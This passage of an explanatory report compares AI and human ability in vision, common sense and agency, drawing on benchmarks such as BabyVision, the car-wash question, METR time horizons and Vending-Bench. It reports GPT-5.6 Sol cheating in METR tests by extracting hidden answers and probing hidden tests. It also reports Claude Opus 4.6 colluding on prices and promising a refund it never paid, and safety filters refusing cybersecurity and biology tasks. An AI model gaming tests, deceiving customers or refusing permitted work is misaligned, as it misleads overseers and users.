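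Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives average scores of about 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini scored about 45%, and most other models scored below the three-year-olds.

Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images. Combined with its score between three-year-olds and six-year-olds on visual puzzles, this is the clearest case of a reversed order in these studies, because the puzzle study, unlike the others, tested people of several ages. The comparison is still rough, since all the children came from one school and Gemini beat the three-year-olds by only about one question out of 20.

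The children's scores are also a reason to doubt that BabyVision tests what people can do before they can speak. Three-year-olds can speak, yet they got most of the questions wrong. The skills evidently develop through much of childhood. Some of the tasks, such as unfolding a cube and predicting how a folded sheet of paper will look, resemble school puzzles, and Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 when they chose the tasks.

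Chen and colleagues propose that models fail because of a "verbalization bottleneck". They think current models turn an image into something like a description and reason from that, losing whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. Models did comparatively well on patterns that follow a rule, which a description can capture. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both scored 67.9% on one set of logical patterns, but no model scored more than 21.2% on counting blocks, where adults made no mistakes. If this explanation is right, what a model learns early depends on how well words can capture the task rather than on when children learn it. That would fit the hypothesis that there is no fixed order better than the hypothesis that the human order is reversed.

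More recent results support part of this account. *ResVision* (November 2026) tested a method for resizing images and inspecting parts of them without losing context. The results are averages over four models.

| Type of question | Models unaided | Models with ResVision | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart | 42% | 78% | 92% |
| Recognising patterns | 64% | 90% | 98% |
| Understanding space | 40% | 68% | 95% |
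| Following lines and paths | 40% | 51% | 95% |

The overall average, weighted by the number of questions, rises from 44% to 72%. So a large part of the failure to tell similar shapes apart came from how the systems handled images, and that failure is weak evidence of whether the models had "learned" to compare shapes. Scores on following lines improved much less. Earlier, when Chen and colleagues trained a small model on similar puzzles, its overall score rose but its score on following lines did not.

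AI models also have trouble following lines on ActiveVision, a benchmark from July 2026. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, designed it for tasks in which a person has to keep looking back at the picture, such as tracing a rope through a heap or counting separate fields in an aerial photograph. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% of the 85 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%, the same as when it was given the questions without the pictures. Setting its reasoning effort to the maximum raised its score to 10.6% and increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold.

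Strict scoring explains only some of this. Several tasks require a list, such as every labelled point along a path, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so even occasional random errors would give a model a low score on long paths. But models mostly went wrong within the first one or two steps, whereas a model making occasional random errors would usually get the first few points right. Models also missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count, and when asked to find differences between two pictures, they often answered that there were none.

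Models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing code. An agent built on Claude Fable 5 scored 50.6%, and the two others that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 37.6% and 24.7%. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question, compared with about half a minute for a person, and often failed to notice when their code had gone wrong. In one maze, for example, the code classified a shadow on a hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the false route. In this case weak perception limited agency, because an agent that cannot check its work visually cannot correct its mistakes. The arguments for the package view predict this kind of dependence.

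ActiveVision is weak evidence about developmental order. It has no results from children, and nobody would expect a toddler to do some of its tasks, such as comparing fine details of two signal traces. It mainly shows that in mid-2026 AI systems were far below the adult level in one set of abilities and far above it in others.

The newest models have closed at least some of the gaps in basic vision. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the human raters on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam. That exam and ActiveVision test different things, so a model could do well on one and still fail the other. But GPT-5.5 is a generation older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so its failures are not reliable evidence of what current models can do.

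### Infants do not take picture quizzes

Psychologists usually rely on looking time when they say that infants know an object still exists behind a screen. Babies look longer at events that surprise them, so an experimenter can compare how long they look at a toy that seems to vanish with how long they look at an ordinary event. The baby does not have to read a question, compare four options or remember where a ball went during a shuffle. A model that fails a question with those demands might lack the concept, or it might have the concept and fail at something else the question requires.

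Li and colleagues tried ten ways of wording the instructions, and most made little difference. But when they added a short explanation of the concept the question was about, accuracy rose by more than 6%. A model without the concept could hardly learn it from a sentence or two, so the models probably failed some questions without the explanation because they didn't recognise which concept was being tested.

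The grammar study had the opposite bias, because the children had to produce a structure in ordinary speech, while the models only had to assign a higher probability to one sentence than to another. The models' test was much easier, and more like measuring a baby's surprise. These differences in method may partly explain why models seem to follow children in grammar but lag behind infants in knowledge of objects. A fairer comparison would test object knowledge by measuring the probability a video model assigns to a toy vanishing.

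Text shortcuts also distort the comparison by raising scores on advanced tests. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, without seeing the images. Such a question may contain enough text for a model trained on a lot of writing to guess the answer, but a question about which of two lines reaches the blue bin does not. A model that does well on the first kind of question and badly on the second may therefore be better at reading than at seeing, rather than better at advanced tasks than at elementary ones.

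Most of the human samples are too small to give precise norms. CoreCognition used 20 online workers to check its questions, and ActiveVision used three people. This imprecision matters little when people score above 90% and models around 10%, but it matters more for CoreCognition's closer results, such as GPT-4o's five-point lead over people at tool use.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. His explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning for perhaps only a hundred thousand. The older skills feel easy to us, but they depend on far more elaborate mechanisms and so take more effort to build into a machine.

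This made sense when programmers had to write down the rules, because people can explain how they do long division but not how they recognise a face. Today's models learn from examples, so nobody has to explain the rules. However, a version of the problem may remain in the training data. People rarely write down what everyone can see, and the exact shape of a tangled rope is very hard to put into words, so text would be a poor source for learning the skills that feel easiest to people. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results.

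The evolutionary age of a skill alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is for machines, though, since some old skills came easily or early. Moving towards food or warmth is among the oldest abilities in nature, and a thermostat does something similar. Recognition of speech and of objects in photographs improved greatly in the 2010s, several years before language models became good at competition mathematics. The large collections of labelled photographs and recordings that researchers had by then explain this improvement better than the age of the skills does.

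A more basic objection is that the paradox may reflect which tasks people choose to compare. Researchers focus on the surprising cases, where a task is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They rarely write about tasks that are easy for both, such as telling a red square from a blue one, or test models on tasks that are hopeless for both, such as forecasting share prices ten years ahead.

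This kind of selection can make the order look reversed even when difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers study all 50 of the surprising tasks, those easy for only one of the two, but only five that are easy for both and five that are hard for both, the correlation among the tasks they study is −0.67.

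Humanity's First Exam is plainly open to this objection, because its designers looked for questions that machines get wrong. ActiveVision is too, because its tasks are meant to make any system fail if it looks once and then reasons from a description. CoreCognition is less exposed, since its 12 abilities came from developmental psychology, but it also shows the least clear reversal of the human order. To test the paradox properly, researchers would have to draw a large sample of tasks from existing norms of child development, with the age at which most children pass each one, before checking how AI does on them.

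One part of Moravec's argument does not depend on the choice of tasks. If evolution has refined human vision for so long, ordinary adults should be very good at it, and they are. Typical adults score 94% on BabyVision, but most would have to guess on a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that scored 50% on both would be far below them on BabyVision and well above them on the science questions. So AI can overtake adults in science long before it does in vision.

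## How close are AI systems to human common sense?

Ordinary adults are as good at everyday judgement as they are at seeing, so human common sense is a high standard for AI to meet. On written common-sense questions, the best models of 2026 score about as well as adults on average. But an irrelevant detail or a longer prompt can change their answers, and they do much worse when they have to use common sense while searching a kitchen.

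### From hand-written facts to pronoun puzzles

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program that would hold everyday facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce from them what to do. For example, if a traveller who wants to get to the airport is at a desk at home, the car is also at home and the airport is within driving range, the program would deduce that the traveller should walk to the car and then drive. But somebody had to write down every such fact. Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc in 1984 to do this, and over four decades his team entered tens of millions of facts and rules. Cyc found some commercial uses but never came close to adult common sense.

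In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test that did not depend on how a machine stored its knowledge. They called its questions Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published the model for them in 1972:

- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they *feared* violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they *advocated* violence.

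"They" means the councilmen in one sentence and the demonstrators in the other, although grammar allows either meaning in both. The sentences differ in only one word, so a simple rule such as "choose the noun that comes first" gets exactly one of them right. To get both right, a reader seems to need to know that a council can refuse permits to prevent trouble and that people who call for violence are likely to cause it.

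The best program in a 2016 contest did little better than guessing, but within three years language models solved about 90% of the Winograd schemas. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar puzzles, after using a program to remove those that could be solved by word association. People scored 94% and the best model 79%. By 2022 a Google model trained on the set's practice questions scored 96%, which left almost no room to tell better models from worse ones.

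Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense. The original schemas had been online for years, so models may have been trained on them. Such exposure can make a large difference. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Some schemas also contained clues that their designers had missed. In a sentence about lions eating zebras because "they" are predators, a model can work out what "they" refers to just by associating lions with predators. The Yale Review describes a similar shortcut in medicine, where a network was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

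Even a legitimate perfect score on pronoun puzzles would not show that a system can notice for itself when a choice depends on an unstated fact. The puzzles name both candidates and ask the reader to choose, but nobody gives such prompts in ordinary life.

### Trick questions

Newer tests therefore use questions that most people find easy and models tend to get wrong. SimpleBench covers space and time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. It has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI, and each model answers every question five times. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%, and by the end of June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 81.9%.

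The human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people. Each answered 25 questions, according to Tabbit, an AI vendor that collects benchmark results. With 225 answers in all, the human score could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction, so the 1.8-point gap between Claude Fable and people means very little. Tabbit also lists the later Claude Fable 5.1 at about 86%, but marks the figure as unverified. Based on this small sample, the best models seem to have caught up with adults on this test.

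### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Says Walk*). Walking is the wrong answer because the car has to be there, as in the earlier question about the repair shop.

A few days later, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reported asking the car wash question more systematically for Opper, which sells access to AI models. When he asked each model once, 42 of the 53 chose walking. He then asked every model ten more times.

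| Correct answers out of ten | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7–8 | 3 | GLM-5 (8), GPT-5 (7) |
| 1–6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Ten runs are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that is right 75% of the time would still get all ten right in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs. Some of the right answers were also accidental. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, at first correctly recommended driving, but on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

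Wunderlich also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said "drive", almost the same share as GPT-5's seven runs out of ten. But each person answered only once. Someone who realises that the car has to come along will probably realise it every time, so the human result most likely means that about seven in ten people are dependable on this question and the others answered carelessly or missed the point. GPT-5 gave both answers to identical wording, and its user can't tell whether a given answer comes from a run in which it got the question right.

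In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), about 70% of the wrong answers were based only on the distance, and another 20% added arguments such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model noted that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested how surrounding text affects an instruction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in a set order before answering. With the instruction alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. With the instruction inside longer prompts, of the kind companies put into their products, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials for one prompt and six of 20 for another.

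Later models have improved, though not all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in a single run on Opper's *I want to wash my car*. In a poll of 35 models from the first half of 2026, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 still chose walking, including GPT-5.4 Mini, and 12 chose driving. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, says the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. That fits GPT-5.4 Mini, but in Wunderlich's test the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten and GPT-5.2 was never right. (Wunderlich left every model on its default settings, so GPT-5.2 may have done little reasoning.) A correct answer is weaker evidence now than it was in February, because the question and its solution have since spread across the internet.

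### Do the answers depend on the car?

A model could output "drive" because it accounts for the need to have the car at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving whatever the errand. Changing the errand can separate these explanations, since someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle, which is also the principle of the Winograd schema. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp reverses the sensible choice, because a lamp is light enough to carry. For each of ten models they measured *p*ₐ, how often it chose the cautious action (such as driving) when the hidden fact required it, and *p*ᵣ, how often it chose the same action when the edit had removed the reason for it. The difference,

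*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ,

is 1 for a model whose choices follow the hidden fact perfectly and 0 for one that always says "drive".

| | *p*ₐ | *p*ᵣ | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models saw constraints that were not there more often than they missed real ones, so a test made up only of car-wash questions, where the constraint is real, would overrate them all. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on such questions but fourth on *S*. Nine of the ten models had a lower *S* than people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which those same people had largely agreed.

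The models still often missed the constraint that an object had to be present at the destination. They answered correctly 73% of the time in these cases, against 92–100% for other constraints. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they correctly answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

For seven open models, Li and colleagues also measured the probability of each answer as they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but with a shift towards driving. Six of the seven models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that treated the car's presence as essential would prefer driving at every distance.

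The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout, but mainly because its initial preference for walking was weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it rated "walk" only about 2.5 times as likely as "drive". Mentioning the car wash multiplied the odds of driving by about 12, which made "drive" the more likely answer. The same increase would not have changed the answer of a model that started out favouring walking by a thousand to one. When Wunderlich had GPT-OSS-120B write out its reasons, however, it chose walking nine times out of ten.

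### A good average and a dependable answer

A model that is right 90% of the time may always get the same tenth of the questions wrong, or it may have a one-in-ten chance of failing on every question. The second kind is harder to work with because users can't learn by testing it in advance where it will fail.

The newest models' errors are mostly concentrated in a few questions, at least when the wording hardly changes. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right in 92.4% of the question families. If its errors had been random, that figure would have been only about 70%. Similarly, the five best models in Li and colleagues' study gave the right answer at least six times out of seven on 92–95% of the questions.

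Models' unreliability now comes less from chance and more from context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right every time with a short prompt and wrong every time with one of the longer prompts. People also miss things when they are busy or distracted, but few would forget about the car because an employer had first handed them a page of unrelated instructions. By this standard, models are further from human level than their average scores suggest, though nobody has run the long-prompt experiment on a large group of people.

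### Common sense in a kitchen

People use common sense when they act as well as when they answer questions. Liu, Majumder and colleagues (*RoboQuest*, October 2026) tested this in five leading models by having them control a robot arm on a moving base in simulated kitchens. The models had no special training for the task.

The instructions for each of the ten tasks give the robot a goal but leave out something it needs to know. In the search tasks, the missing information is an object's location. In the inspection tasks, it is a property, such as the label on the underside of a mug. In the remaining tasks, the robot has to experiment, for example by placing a ball on a wobbly stand to see which way it rolls. At each of up to 200 steps, the model receives three camera images and chooses a movement. It has to press a button when it judges that the task is done.

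GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2% of its 500 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%. No model ever completed the task of searching a dark kitchen with a lamp.

Liu and colleagues then tested the physical skills separately and supplied the hidden information, and the same three models succeeded 80%, 81% and 72% of the time. The models could nearly always drive to an object and pick it up, but they opened drawers and cabinets in only 30–60% of trials. From these figures alone, clumsiness could still be the main problem, because failures at single steps compound over a long task. However, in the full search tasks the models opened 75–90% of the relevant compartments they tried. Liu and colleagues also traced every failure to the earliest error that the robot never corrected.

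| Earliest error | Example | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Stopping with a drawer still unopened | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision | Seeing the target but never fetching it | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Failed action | Dropping an object | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Side effect | Tipping a mug to read its label and spilling the balls inside | 13% | 7% | 12% |

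When an object stayed hidden, the closed drawer or box had typically appeared in the camera images five or more times, but the models hadn't looked inside. They also rarely prevented predictable messes. Every mug scene included an empty bowl that could hold the balls, but each model used it in only two to eight of its 50 attempts.

Poor judgement does not explain all of this. Claude Opus 5.5 typically had only 24 of its 200 decisions left when it gave up, so it may have stopped because it had worked too slowly to finish. The tasks also require agency and adaptability, and the models differed sharply in adaptability on one puzzle. When a cover hid the locks, so that the robot had to learn by trial and error which bolt blocked which, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%, while GPT-6 Astra's stayed at about 95%. Because Liu and colleagues compared AI systems only with one another,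 their results do not show how people would do with the same slow controls, though most adults would surely think to open the last drawer.

### Having common sense or imitating it

These failures could mean either that models have common sense but apply it unreliably, or that they imitate it from text. The disagreement is older than the car-wash question. In 2022, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network can predict text well only by learning about the world and the people the text describes. The Yale Review, which quotes both sides, adds that people learn by intervening in the world and caring about the consequences, neither of which is part of predicting the next word. Today's leading models also train on images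 and by reinforcement learning, so LeCun and Browning's claim no longer applies to them exactly as stated.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that AI models have the common-sense knowledge needed to recognize an impossible plan. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with such plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each plan with numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, while eight models scored below 30%. These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to make a strong model fail.

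Wu and colleagues' main evidence comes from retesting cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading story, the models recognised that the plan was impossible more than 90% of the time. This is not very surprising, since they had already noticed the problem once. Cases in which a model never mentioned the problem would be more informative. These made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's, but Wu and colleagues did not retest them, so their results do not show whether the models had the relevant knowledge in those cases too.

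They also found that models did much better when told to check first whether a plan was feasible. But every request in their set contains a trap, so a model that only became more suspicious would also improve. Li and colleagues' pairs can detect this, and the benefit almost disappeared when models were tested on them. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved *S*, by 0.04.

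The evidence for imitation also has weaknesses. In *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025) showed older models videos of moving objects and asked whether one of the objects would reach its goal. GPT-4o was right 56.0% of the time when it had correctly identified the relevant objects and 54.4% of the time when it had not. The gap should have been much larger if GPT-4o based its predictions on what it saw. They conclude that models often reach right answers by shortcuts. But guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so GPT-4o had few correct answers beyond chance for shortcuts, or anything else, to explain.

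The two readings make different predictions. If a model has the knowledge but misapplies it, its errors should become rarer when it reasons for longer or when distracting details are removed, even in situations that nobody has written about. If it imitates text, its right answers should cluster around situations that are common in text, and longer reasoning should do little to improve its answers about other situations. A good test would use new pairs of questions, written after the model's training ended, and vary the distractions and the time for reasoning. It would then have the model control a robot in the same situations, to check whether it also uses the knowledge it can state when it acts.

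Neither reading fully fits the evidence so far. When Li and colleagues changed the hidden fact, every model's choices moved in the right direction, and only one model in one scenario got a pair exactly backwards. Memorised phrases alone would be unlikely to produce that result across 100 new scenarios. Yet the distance experiment suggests that the models weigh the need for the car against the short walk, whereas a person who has noticed that the car must be there would ignore the distance.

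## How close are AI systems to human agency?

The robots that gave up a search while a drawer was still closed lacked agency as well as common sense. Agents that work only on a computer do better. By November 2026, the best could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. But in broader tests they still failed most of the long professional jobs, often without noticing their mistakes.

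### The parts of agency

Agency consists of several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. Suppose a woman asks her brother to organise their parents' anniversary party.

- *Carrying out a given goal* means choosing the steps and taking them, such as booking a hall and ordering food.
- *Persisting* means keeping at it for six weeks without losing track of what he has already arranged.
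- *Noticing and repairing errors* means seeing that the hall has confirmed the wrong date and getting it changed.
- *Seeking missing information* means asking whether any guest uses a wheelchair before he chooses the hall.
- *Staying within instructions* means keeping to the budget, and not charging a better band to his parents' card.
- *Setting goals of one's own* would mean deciding that there should be a party before his sister thought of it.

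A system can have one part of agency without another. A thermostat, for example, can keep regulating temperature for years, but it never seeks information that its sensor doesn't supply. Drexler argues that AI services could do nearly any job without pursuing goals of their own. His argument assumes that pursuing one's own goals can be separated from the other abilities that make up agency.

### How METR measures the length of a task

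The best-known measure of agency is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to work as quickly as they can, and treats the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An agent then tries each task six times.

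Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *H* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*),

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%, and it is always shorter. With *H* at 16 hours and *k* at 1, for example, the curve gives these chances:

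| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 64 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 99% |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in the spring of 2026, is close to this example. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the same curve extended to 99% reliability, an employer who wanted that level could hand over only very short tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks and one faulty task could distort the result.

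A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The agent's success rate on tasks of that length averages about 50%, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

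The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. This makes them a good test of whether an agent can pursue a given goal and correct its mistakes, but a poor test of whether it asks for missing information. They don't test whether it can choose a goal.

### From minutes to a working week

The 50% horizon has grown very quickly. METR (2026) published the figures for the first four models below in January 2026, about five weeks before it corrected a statistical mistake, so the 2025 figures are somewhat too high.

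| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, but from 2024 onwards it doubled about every three months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So in software, persistence and error repair seem to have improved together.

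The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because the test had too few hard tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Even that may be slightly out of date, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra three days earlier (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

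The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without assuming that the human times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people work at very different speeds, and a systematic error as large as those differences would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could be 7 hours or 37. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look easier than they are.

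Cheating also complicates the measurement. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built tricks into its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. Its time horizon therefore depended heavily on how the testers treated those runs. Finding hidden answers takes persistence and skill, so these attempts are evidence of some parts of agency, but they also suggest the model is less able to stay within instructions.

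### Real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents therefore had close to even odds of completing a task of around three hours, whereas METR's tests suggested even odds on tasks that would take a person a working week.

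Naam uses such data to argue that the popular charts of AI progress are wrong. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague requests and broken tools. He finds that the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

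Part of the gap comes from how the two sources time people. METR's professionals are new to each task, while a researcher who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Many tasks that METR counts as 20 hours might therefore take two hours inside a company. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and may hold back those they expect to go badly or hand over those they don't want to do. Naam is too hard on the charts, because METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. But his figures are a better guide to what an agent can do unsupervised in a real workplace.

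The results also depend heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. Monitoring requires patience and the ability to recognise familiar signs of trouble, and software is well suited to both. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

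### Office and freelance work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can use a computer as an office worker does, by operating ordinary programs on a screen. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the part that works without internet access, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra took about 40 minutes per task.

These scores give partial credit, so an agent that did nine-tenths of every task would score 90%, even though its employer would have to finish every job. Under strict scoring, which counts only finished tasks, Astra's result could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but strict scoring is closer to what people mean when they say someone can do a job.

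The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance work well enough that a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human judges assessed each agent's work by comparing it with the freelancer's. The best agent at the time passed on 2.5% of the projects. Typical failures included damaged files and videos that stopped short, and an agent that checked its work before handing it in would catch many of these.

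That result is too old to describe current agents, but agents also score low on a newer test with similarly long tasks. The test, GDPx, was announced by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields, from chip design to law, and allows an agent up to eight hours for each task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. In finance, where the agent must find what it needs among thousands of files, only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero.

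Some of the failures came from safety filters, which made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse work in cybersecurity and biology. Astra would have come first if those fields had been excluded. Filters are unlikely to explain the zeros in law, however. Tamindir reports no human score for GDPx, so it is unclear how many of the tasks a competent professional would finish in eight hours.

### Running a shop

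Keeping a business running for months tests persistence better than a task with a fixed end. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. No single step is difficult, so most failures come from losing track of the business.

In Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending machine business, the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one person who tried it. But in its worst runs, it lost track of orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, and then failed to recover. A person who had misread a delivery date would probably check the machine for the goods. In one run, the model concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

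Later models kept going for much longer. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder, year-long version of the simulation with about $8,000, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. It also agreed prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Its persistence had improved much more than its judgement about how to run a business honestly.

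Some of the improvement in persistence comes from the harness, the software that runs the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the harness replaces earlier work with a summary, which may leave out why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. This is a legitimate aid, since people use diaries for the same purpose, but the model still has to recognise when it is missing something worth looking up.

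In a real shop, an AI also has to handle unreasonable requests from customers. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, retells an episode from an Anthropic trial in which an employee jokingly asked the AI shopkeeper for a one-inch cube of tungsten. The AI took the request as a sign of wider demand, ordered a supply of cubes and lost money when they did not sell. A human colleague would have recognised the joke. In this case weak common sense limited the AI's agency, as one would expect if agency depends on common sense.

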